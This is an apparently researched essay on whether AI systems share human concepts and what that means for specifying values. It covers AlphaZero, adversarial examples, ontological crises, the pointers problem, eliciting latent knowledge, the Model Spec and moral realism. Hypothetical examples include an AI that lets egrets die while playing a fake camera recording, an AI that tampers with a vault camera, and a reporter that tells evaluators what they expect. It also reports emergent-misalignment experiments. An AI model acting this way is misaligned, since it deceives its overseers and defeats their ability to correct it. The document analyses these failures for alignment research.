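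In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared continuations it preferred with worse ones and searched its internal state for directions that separated the two, treating each direction as a candidate concept.

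They kept a candidate only if positions illustrating it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find good moves in other positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27% of the rest because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts but were never told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles.

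| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions. Some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles, or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

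In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Because of that weakness, White could later safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but recognising which positions call for this combination was new, so AlphaZero seems to have grouped together positions that people had not.

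These AlphaZero concepts may be unusually easy to translate, because the researchers discarded any that another network could not learn. The study therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would be unable to learn.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for the concepts they find in machines. Researchers found a part of a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A familiar name makes it easy to assume that the machine's concept is the same as the human one and to overlook cases where they differ.

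Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training only the vector that encodes each word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word made the model keep to limits on length, another made its answers more varied, and a third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer. People already had the concepts of length and variety, so the first two words show that people can teach a model a human concept in this way. Only the third is an attempt to name a machine's concept.

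Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description of an AI system's concept in existing words might be possible, but point out that people can't easily build on one, as English speakers do when they combine "house" with other words to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". A grandmaster with a page-long description of one of AlphaZero's concepts might still fail to notice the concept during a game, so a concept could be translated without the grandmaster using it by default.

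They also reject the view that larger models will eventually share all our concepts. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, because such systems will know things that people don't. They also expect networks to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer.

### How an invisible change alters a verdict

In the best-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice. A network that had recognised the panda now labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

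A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results, and that the total is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a gibbon. Changing one value by 0.4% of its range makes almost no difference. But suppose someone changes every value by that much, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, the total rises by

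100,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 4

which multiplies the odds by about 55. A 10% chance of a gibbon becomes an 86% chance. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can build up through their layers in a similar way.

Pictures altered to fool one network often fool others too, and often produce the same wrong label. This counts against researchers' early assumption that these mistakes came from accidental quirks of one network or its training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks have all learned the same real patterns, which people don't notice.

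A feature, in their sense, is any number calculated from a picture. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average over pictures x, so that it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the most damaging small change to each picture. If the average is 0.2 but invisible changes to the pictures can lower it to −0.3, the feature is useful but not robust.

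To test the proposal, Ilyas and colleagues invisibly altered pictures so that a network would misclassify each one. They then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, these labels would look wrong. But a new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered photographs. It had learned to recognise real cats from invisible patterns in pictures of other things.

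They also made a collection of pictures that kept mainly the robust features. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much harder to fool, so at least part of the vulnerability comes from the pictures and not only from the training method.

### Errors, artefacts or real regularities?

The experiments don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed some that don't use these features and don't teach a network anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features can interfere with one another.

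*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) connects the dispute to Goodman's "grue". Quine's appeal to evolution may explain why people prefer "green", but it doesn't show that the patterns we ignore are useless for prediction. If the features people can't see keep giving correct predictions on new photographs, they are projectible, even though nobody would think of using them. Some sciences might make faster progress with such features than with ones that people understand.

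Buckner suggests that some of the invisible features may be artefacts of the way deep networks process pictures, which would put them somewhere between errors and discoveries. A lens flare in a photograph is a similar case, since the camera produced it and it wasn't part of the scene, but it can help someone work out where the sun was. Buckner wants researchers to develop a theory for telling which features are artefacts. The experiment with wrong labels doesn't rule out that some are, because neural networks both created the altered pictures and learned from them.

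People may not be completely immune to altered pictures either. In one experiment that Buckner describes, such pictures could fool people who had only a moment to look. In another, people did well above chance at guessing which labels networks would give to strange images. *MAME*, a more recent comparison of human and machine vision, found that people and networks agree on high-level features of images but differ in the early stages of processing.

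Whether the invisible features are real matters less to someone trying to teach a machine a category. A network that uses them may be very good at finding cats in ordinary photographs. But it may also label an altered picture a cat when the picture still plainly shows a dog, and a person who asked for pictures of cats does not want that one. The network and the person sort almost all ordinary photographs the same way, but they use different criteria for what makes something a cat.

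### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, offers an explanation for both this agreement and its limits. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs. These animals have very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all needed to swim fast. Their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they have a very different shape.

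On this view, minds arrive at the same concepts when they have similar data, similar needs and similar limits on memory and computation. Any mind in our universe would benefit from treating an apple as one object instead of tracking about 10^25 separate quantities. Visiting aliens of about our size would probably also have categories for containers, paths and tools. If they studied human records, they might learn the concepts "chair", "money" and "promise".

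The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts agreement, but attributes it to the structure of the world, which the essay treats as only one of several causes. The theorem about natural latents identifies cases where that structure allows a good summary, but it does not show which summaries a particular learner will use, or whether the learner will keep using them when its training changes.

The essay's main example is a method by Fort and colleagues for training image classifiers. These classifiers receive each picture at several resolutions at once and have to give consistent answers. According to the essay, attempts to fool them produce changes that people can understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack adds a dark outline and makes the white parts look like snow, and to turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it colours the animal green and adds spikes. The essay concludes that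 networks can learn human-like visual categories from internet pictures, but only if their design forces them to treat different scales alike.

The example is suggestive, but the changes to the image depend on the method of attack as well as on the classifier. Although one attack draws spikes on an elephant, another might succeed with changes too small to see. The example is therefore better evidence that design affects which categories a network learns than that this design has given the network our categories.

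### Replies to the hypothesis

Some readers doubted that the hypothesis differs much from the one it is meant to replace. Wings evolved several times because of the physics of flight, so it is hard to separate their convergence from the structure of the world. One commenter argued that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to almost every mind. The commenter added that if agents had to share much more than these pressures to agree, the claim would be too weak to be interesting.

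The two hypotheses make different predictions here. If those two pressures are enough, agents with different senses and purposes should still agree on many categories. AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts fit that prediction, but chess is a small world with fixed rules, where players have the same goal. Another commenter expected much less agreement in a more open-ended game, where players can build their world in many ways and what they learn depends more on the path they take.

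Commenters also argued about whether the world determines which things are close together. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be spread out when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter concluded that natural categories would require a natural way of measuring similarity, and that nobody has shown that one exists. Another replied that information theory avoids the problem. If dots come from two sources, stretching and bending the picture can hide the clusters, but the shortest description of the dots will still include two sources.

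That reply works if the change keeps all the information and leaves each dot as a separate observation. It works less well if agents start from different observations, as with the two beads on a wire, where a change of description removed the natural latent. It also doesn't help when two agents have the same information but weight parts of it differently, as people and GPT-3.5 did with colour.

One commenter proposed a more direct test, in which one learner labels a set of examples, a second learner trains on those labels, and researchers check whether the two agree about examples that neither has used. Many rules fit any set of training examples, so agreement on new examples would mean that both learners tend to choose the same rule. Researchers could repeat the test with learners that differ in their senses, designs or goals to find out which differences make them disagree.

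Such a test would also need deliberately difficult examples. The essay points out that human and machine categories can differ even when no one is trying to fool the machine. If a program adjusts a picture to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows an apple, the result may not look like an apple to anyone.

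## What happens to stated values when the categories differ?

It does little harm if a classifier is sure that a meaningless picture shows an apple. A mismatch like this matters more when an AI system has to act on what somebody wants. Suppose a warden asks an AI system to keep the egrets in a nesting colony alive, and a camera films the colony. Four situations are possible:

| Situation | The birds | The camera picture | Value to the warden |
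|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alive | Shows birds | 10 |
| 2 | Alive | Shows no birds | 10 |
| 3 | Dead | Shows birds, because an old recording is playing | 0 |
| 4 | Dead | Shows no birds | 0 |

The warden has two categories, "alive" {1, 2} and "dead" {3, 4}. If the AI's categories are {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, it draws a distinction the warden doesn't care about, but the warden's values carry over exactly, with {1} and {2} worth 10 each and {3, 4} worth 0.

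Now suppose the AI sorts situations by what the camera shows, so that its categories are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each category mixes situations that the warden separates, one worth 10 and one worth 0. If all four situations are equally likely, both categories are worth 5 on average, and the AI is indifferent between them. Even if it is entirely willing to serve the warden, it has no reason to choose one action over another.

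This is different from being wrong about the facts. Levine describes a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. A better map would fix the drone, but the egret AI might have no false beliefs about the camera picture to correct.

### When 99% agreement is not enough

In practice the four situations would not be equally likely, because living birds usually show up on camera and dead ones usually don't. If situations 1 and 4 each occur 49.5% of the time, and situations 2 and 3 each occur 0.5% of the time, the average value of {1, 3} is 9.9 and that of {2, 4} is 0.1. The AI is then no longer indifferent but strongly prefers pictures with birds in them, and its verdict matches the warden's in 99% of ordinary cases.

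An AI that only reported on the colony would be wrong about one time in a hundred. But suppose that it also chooses what to do, and that protecting the birds costs 3 while playing an old recording costs 1:

| Plan | Score by the AI's categories | Value to the warden |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the birds | 9.9 − 3 = 6.9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Let them die and play a recording | 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

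The AI picks the recording every time. More experience of ordinary days would not help, because even if agreement rose to 99.9% and the average value of {1, 3} rose to 9.99, the recording would still win by the same margin.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once somebody optimises for it. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, takes the law to imply that an approximate statement of someone's values is almost never good enough. The egret example supports a slightly weaker claim. If faking the picture cost 5 instead of 1, the AI would protect the birds, even with the wrong categories. The errors do damage when the AI can exploit them and doing so costs less than achieving what the person values. A more capable system can exploit more of them, though, and will often find ones that cost less to exploit.

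### An agent that replaces its own model

The warden and the AI could also start with the same categories and come to differ as the AI learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considered an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

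One option is to define an agent's goals by its sensor readings, since the agent keeps its sensors when it changes its model. De Blanc rejected this because people usually care about the world, not the readings. An agent with such a goal would also have a reason to tamper with its sensors, as the egret AI does.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal instead. For each state s of the new model, one finds the probability φ(o | s) that it corresponds to each state o of the old one. The value of the new state is then the average

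U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Finding φ also requires a second map, from the old model to the new one. A computer searches for the pair of maps that make the two models behave as much alike as possible, without using the names of the states. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings.

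De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the ends with the ends, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle position was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position was worth 0, as it should be. If the goal had been to stand in the second position, the new middle position would have been worth about half as much as the new second one. It is hard to say whether that is right, because the old goal never distinguished these cases.

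De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. It works only for models with a finite number of states and an unchanged set of sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The search can also get stuck on a poor answer, so de Blanc ran it ten times.

A faster computer would not solve the egret problem, because the procedure finds the closest match between two models, and that match may not be close enough. Suppose the AI replaced a model based on "alive" and "dead" with one based on the camera picture. In the 99% version, the two models behave almost identically, so the procedure would probably match "alive" with "shows birds" and give the recording a nearly perfect score.

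### Valuing things that nobody observes

The warden cares about the birds, not the picture of them. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that most human values are like this. People value trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, all of which are latent variables in their own models of the world. They want these things to actually go well, not just to believe that they are.

Suppose an AI learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the news ignores. The person doesn't notice it and ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another, the genocide is in the news, and the person ranks that world low. The AI could conclude that the person objects mainly to genocide being reported.

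Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a complicated plan, and some plans may not fit a person's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval person's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because someone may care about the happiness of people their choices will never affect, and no choice can reveal that.

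Wentworth concludes that an AI trying to help a person will predict badly if it relies on the person's model where that model is wrong, but its own model may not contain the things the person values. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model. The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which the AI's model must contain the information in the person's variables, but someone still has to find that information and use it to specify the AI's goal.

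Demski illustrates the difficulty with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model those links in detail without having a variable for depression. If people ask it to cure depression, it should not try to convince them that depression has been cured. It also should not rely on their cruder model, since they asked for its help because it understands the problem better.

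Demski argues that even the best available translation may be bad, and that an AI should then recognise the failure instead of going ahead. Demski would rather have people judge whether the AI's estimates track what they care about. A patient can reasonably trust an outstanding psychiatrist's view of their depression over their own, even if the psychiatrist thinks about depression quite differently. This seems a better standard than a close match between models, but the patient has to be able to recognise a good psychiatrist. Likewise, the warden would need some reason other than the camera picture to trust the AI's reports.

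Sometimes nothing in either model determines how to translate values from one to the other. Demski imagines people who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who then learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep these values and drop the explanation. They could drop every value they had justified by the ghosts and keep only pleasures such as dancing. Or they could keep some of the values and discard those that the belief in ghosts had distorted. De Blanc's procedure would pick an answer by comparing the two models, but these people might want to reflect before choosing one.

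### Asking the model what it knows

If an AI knows that the birds are dead, the simplest solution would be to ask it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the task of training a model to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report of the same name, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

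Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted pictures people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that this would happen. More cameras would help, but the researchers did not want to depend on installing sensors faster than an AI could find ways around them.

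They considered adding a second part to the AI, a "reporter", which answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answered honestly in harder cases. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts the AI's variables into human ones. The AI might track what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The reporter finds the point where the diamond is and checks which description applies.
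- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and says that.

The egret example shows why training may not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. In situations 1 and 4 the camera is right, so both reporters give the same answers. In situation 3 the direct translator says the birds are dead, and the human simulator says they are alive. If the training cases all resemble situations 1 and 4, both reporters score perfectly. If training includes a case like situation 3 and the warden wrongly labels it "alive", the human simulator scores higher.

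In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. In June 2026 Friedl, Ward and colleagues, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a limit on one broad way of solving the problem. They defined an honest answer as the value the agent considers most likely. During training, evaluators reward each answer that matches their own best guess.

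If evaluators make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that scores as well as possible under all conditions is provably dishonest, because it says what the evaluators would say. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because an agent that cannot predict them may still do best by being honest.

The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor one agent over another when both are equally capable in training, it may produce an agent that imitates the evaluators instead of an honest one. For example, engineers might correctly label every piece of code in the training set as working or faulty. An agent that learned to predict the engineers' labels would do as well as one that learned to detect faults, until the code contained a fault too subtle for the engineers to notice.

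This is close to Goodman's puzzle about "grue", because "what is true" and "what the evaluators would say" fit the training data equally well. The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The theorem does not imply that training is likely to produce a dishonest agent. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour honest agents for some other reason, such as their simplicity, or to methods that use information from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest experiments on the latter. More encouragingly, they also proved that if an agent is capable enough and has the information it needs, its honest answers are also the true ones, so rewarding true answers does reward honesty.

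Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. The difficulty therefore arises even when the categories match, and a mismatch would probably make it worse. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as particularly hard when the two models differ severely. One likely reason is that a direct translator then needs a long and complicated dictionary, while a human simulator needs only a model of people. Training that favours simple solutions would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

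### How alien would an AI's concepts be?

How much this matters in practice depends on how different an AI's categories turn out to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has described the concepts inside AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) treats this claim as the main source of disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky. Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into a powerful AI's model without much trouble, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%.

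Wentworth also describes what would follow if Yudkowsky were right and the AI could not represent any faithful translation of human concepts. It could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations with anything they recognised. If it cared about keeping "humans" around, it would use its own version of the category, and might replace us with something that also qualified but needed fewer resources. In that case, Wentworth would consider 99% a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

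Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than that description, since he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they concern what an agent can do, and much more when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI that never experiences anything like effort might lack the reflective concept "easy to understand", or might have separate categories for problems that yield to different methods. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) heavily reflective.

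Other participants in the discussion objected. One argued that an AI has to predict people to deal with them, and that the easiest way to predict them is to model what they value. Human values would then appear somewhere in the AI's model, although nothing would make the AI adopt them. Another pointed out that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't read our physics books either, and would have to rediscover science by slow experiment. This is a good argument against a total mismatch, but it is less effective against the one Yudkowsky described, since an AI could learn physics from books without sharing our reflective concepts.

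So the two agree about electrons and disagree mostly about values. But most experiments comparing AI systems with people have used things like birds, lorries and fruit. Those results are evidence against a thoroughly alien AI, but they provide much less evidence about "harm" or "consent". It is also unclear which moral and social concepts are reflective. One participant in the discussion classed "marriage" as non-reflective, along with "apple" and "gluon".

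Yudkowsky also suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training can reliably give an AI any intended goal, even when the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth replied that they probably didn't differ much on this, because neither of them expects ordinary training to do so.

### Doing without a privileged ontology

People can state values without first settling this disagreement. *The AI is the model*, an essay on learning what people want, argues that there is no single correct level at which to describe human desires. Someone who wants to go to the gym, for example, does not want a particular arrangement of atoms. If no set of categories is uniquely correct, people need methods that work without one. Three candidates are written principles, continued correction and the use of several classifications at once.

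Written principles use ordinary words and leave the AI to apply them. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its actions and uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

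These explanations rely on more ordinary words, such as "truthful" and "affected", so they work only if the model already applies such words much as people do. That is a reasonable assumption in familiar cases for models that have learned from human writing. A current language model can tell a living egret from a recording of one, but it might be less clear whether "keep the egrets alive" permits moving them all to cages. Definitions don't settle such cases very well even among people. For example, the taxonomists who shared a definition of species still disagreed about a flatworm.

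Well-chosen examples can help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. For the egrets, this would be like giving only situations 1 and 4 as examples. Situations 2 and 3 are also needed to convey that the birds matter and the picture does not. A document also has no effect until training makes the model follow it, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

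If people can keep correcting an AI, its original instructions can be less complete, because people can change them when something goes wrong. The new Model Spec provides for this too, with an added principle on cooperating with human monitoring, correction and stopping, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports. If the AI moved the egrets to cages, the warden could object, and the two would not have needed to agree about cages in advance.

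Correction works only if people notice the mistake while they can still undo it. The warden would never object to situation 3, because the picture looks fine, and by the time anyone visited the colony the birds would be dead. The AI also has to share a few categories about correction itself, such as who counts as an overseer, what counts as stopping and what counts as misleading someone. An AI that told the warden nothing false but left the recording playing might not classify that as interfering with oversight. If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, these are among the categories an AI is least likely to share. Still, a few categories are easier to teach and test than everything people value.

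The remaining method is to require an action to be acceptable under several classifications. De Blanc suggested that an agent could hold many models at once, with its goal translated into each of them beforehand. If the agent averaged the results, a very high score under one model could outweigh low scores under the others, so a more cautious rule rejects any action that is unacceptable under even one model. A conservation agency following this rule would not have to decide whether giraffes are one species or four, because it would approve a plan only if it was acceptable under both classifications.

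In the egret example, giving both "alive" and "shows birds" a veto would rule out the recording. It would also rule out situation 2, in which the birds are well but out of the camera's view. Each further classification given a veto rules out more harmless actions, and with enough of them the AI might not be allowed to do anything.

The veto also depends on at least one classification on the list making the distinction that matters. Adding a second camera would not save the birds if the AI could replace both cameras' pictures with the same recording. Suppose three classifications each wrongly accept one bad plan in a hundred. If their errors are independent, only one bad plan in a million gets past all three, but if they all make the same errors, one in a hundred still does. Networks trained on similar data often do make the same errors. For example, the same altered picture can fool many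 networks. Even with independent errors, an AI that could search through a billion bad plans would find about a thousand that all three classifications accept.

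## Is goodness a kind that an AI would find?

An AI that has to rule out bad plans needs some idea of what makes a plan bad. "Good" and "bad" are categories too, and an AI could have the same concepts of "egret", "alive" and even "promise" as people but still disagree with them about which plans are good.

### The things people value and value itself

Two doctors can agree that a dying patient is in pain, wants to go home and would live a month longer in hospital, and still disagree about whether to send the patient home. Pain, wishes and length of life are examples of what Wentworth calls the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. Wentworth once thought it about 70% likely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that these inputs are natural abstractions, and later raised that to at least 85%. Wentworth was less sure that human values themselves are a natural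 abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

If Wentworth is right, an AI could learn "person", "health" and "promise" just by learning to predict the world, but might need something more to learn what people want done about them. But these concepts are not clearly separate from the values. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) argues that "human" and "person", as moral explanations use them, are thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. Calling a being a person may already imply that others owe it something. For example, people who disagree about whether an embryo is a person often agree about its biology. Some of Wentworth's inputs may therefore be as hard to share as the values.

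### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, treated goodness as a property cluster. People need food, medical care, friendship, shared work and some control over their own lives. Boyd thought the things that meet these needs tend to support one another, and that mutual respect, democracy and education help keep them together. "Good" refers to this cluster, and people can use the word competently while being wrong about much of what belongs to it, just as they used "water" before anyone knew chemistry.

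On this view, an AI could discover what is good for people by studying them, much as a vet can learn what is good for horses. A model trained on many accounts of human lives might form the category "good for people" simply because it helps predict how those lives go.

Whether the goods cluster is an empirical question. A country can be rich, healthy and well educated while giving its citizens little say in how they live, so the cluster may be loose. The cluster also depends on human needs. One reader of the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that human moral instincts suit an intelligent primate living in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not share our idea of good. An AI could still learn our idea by studying us, but would have less reason to arrive at it from its own experience.

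### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's account with a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth. Boyd held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, roughly the one that leads people, over time, to apply the word as they do. In the version in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), the property that regulates "right" on Earth might be maximising happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to praise actions and decide what to do, but a different property, perhaps respect for individual rights, regulates their word.

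Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a sixth person for the organs. An Earthling says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it would be wrong. As Levy describes the case in *Moore on Twin Earth*, different properties regulate the use of "right" in the two places. If Boyd's account is correct, both speakers could be telling the truth about different properties, and they would disagree no more than two people do when one uses "bank" for a riverside and the other for a lender. But most people feel that they do disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" must mean the same thing in both places despite this difference.

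*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think this objection is fatal to every theory it applies to. Others distrust the intuition behind it. Jorn Sonderholm tried to explain it away, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story is less persuasive when told in more detail. It also suggests that a realist can locate the conflict in the final decision about what to do. That seems the most useful reply here, because even if the two speakers mean different things by "right", the surgeon can't follow both.

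The same problem could arise with an AI. Suppose training rewards answers that human raters like, and their approval comes to regulate how the AI uses "good". Boyd's theory then seems to imply that the AI speaks truly when it calls a comforting lie good, because its word "good" refers to what raters approve of. Horgan and Timmons would say that the AI is mistaken about morality, but the user is told the lie on either view.

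A model trained on human text learns the word "good" both from authors who care most about happiness and from authors who care most about rights, so perhaps no single property regulates its use of the word.

### Does "good" have a most natural meaning?

Lewis's idea that naturalness helps settle what words mean is known as reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract words. Philosophers including Mark van Roojen have used it to answer Horgan and Timmons. If one moral property is much more natural than similar ones, "right" could refer to it on both planets. The two communities would then be talking about the same property, and at least one would be making mistakes.

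This works only if there is such a property. Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of its definition in terms of basic physics, and by that measure goodness would be very unnatural. It might count as more natural on Schaffer's view that every level of science has its own natural properties, but then someone would have to show that ethics describes a level of its own.

Even if the reply succeeds, it would help less with AI than it seems to. Reference magnetism determines what a word refers to, but not how well its users apply it. An AI's "good" could refer to real goodness while the AI applied the word wrongly most of the time. The reply would help someone specify values only if training also led the AI to track the natural property. Training tends to favour simple patterns, but the simplest one in human praise might be "what people like me say they approve of".

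Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises the harder problem of which normative concepts an agent should use. A community could have a word "ought*" that settles what its members do, just as "ought" does for us, but applies to different actions. We can say that an agent ought to use our concept, and they can say that it ought* to use theirs. There seems to be no neutral word for asking which concept is better. Eklund considers the response that a concept's role in settling what to do determines what it refers to. "Ought" and "ought*" would then refer to the same thing, and one community would be wrong about it.

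A language model could have learned the word "ought" from human writing while something closer to "would score well" determined its actions. Asking the model whether it ought to act as it does would then test only how well it uses the word.

John McDowell's work on thick concepts suggests that even learning to use a moral word could be hard for an outsider. He argued in the early 1980s that someone who didn't share, or at least understand, the concerns behind a concept such as cruelty might be unable to predict where people would apply it next. Leaving a child out of a game can be cruel, for example, while giving the same child a painful injection can be kind. If no neutral description captures what cruel acts have in common, a machine that knew only such descriptions would fail on new cases.

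Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They concluded that there must be some pattern to learn, even if nobody can write it down. Neural networks are good at learning such patterns, and one trained on human text is trained on millions of uses of "cruel" by people who care about suffering. McDowell could reply that people rely on that concern to extend the pattern, so a learner without it may extend the pattern differently, most likely in cases unlike any in the text.

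### When bad advice spreads

Experiments offer some evidence about whether language models treat good and bad as categories. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took a well-behaved model and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

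*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results at OpenAI from training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Good behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the bad answers. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving bad answers at 0.5%. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment* reports preliminary results in which training a model on good answers about bioethics also improved its answers about environmental policy.

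One explanation is that the models have found a moral kind. Careless car repairs and bank robbery look very different, but both harm people, and a model that connects them seems to be grouping actions by whether they are wrong. If Boyd is right that goods form a cluster, wrongs might form one too, and training a model on some wrongs could teach it others.

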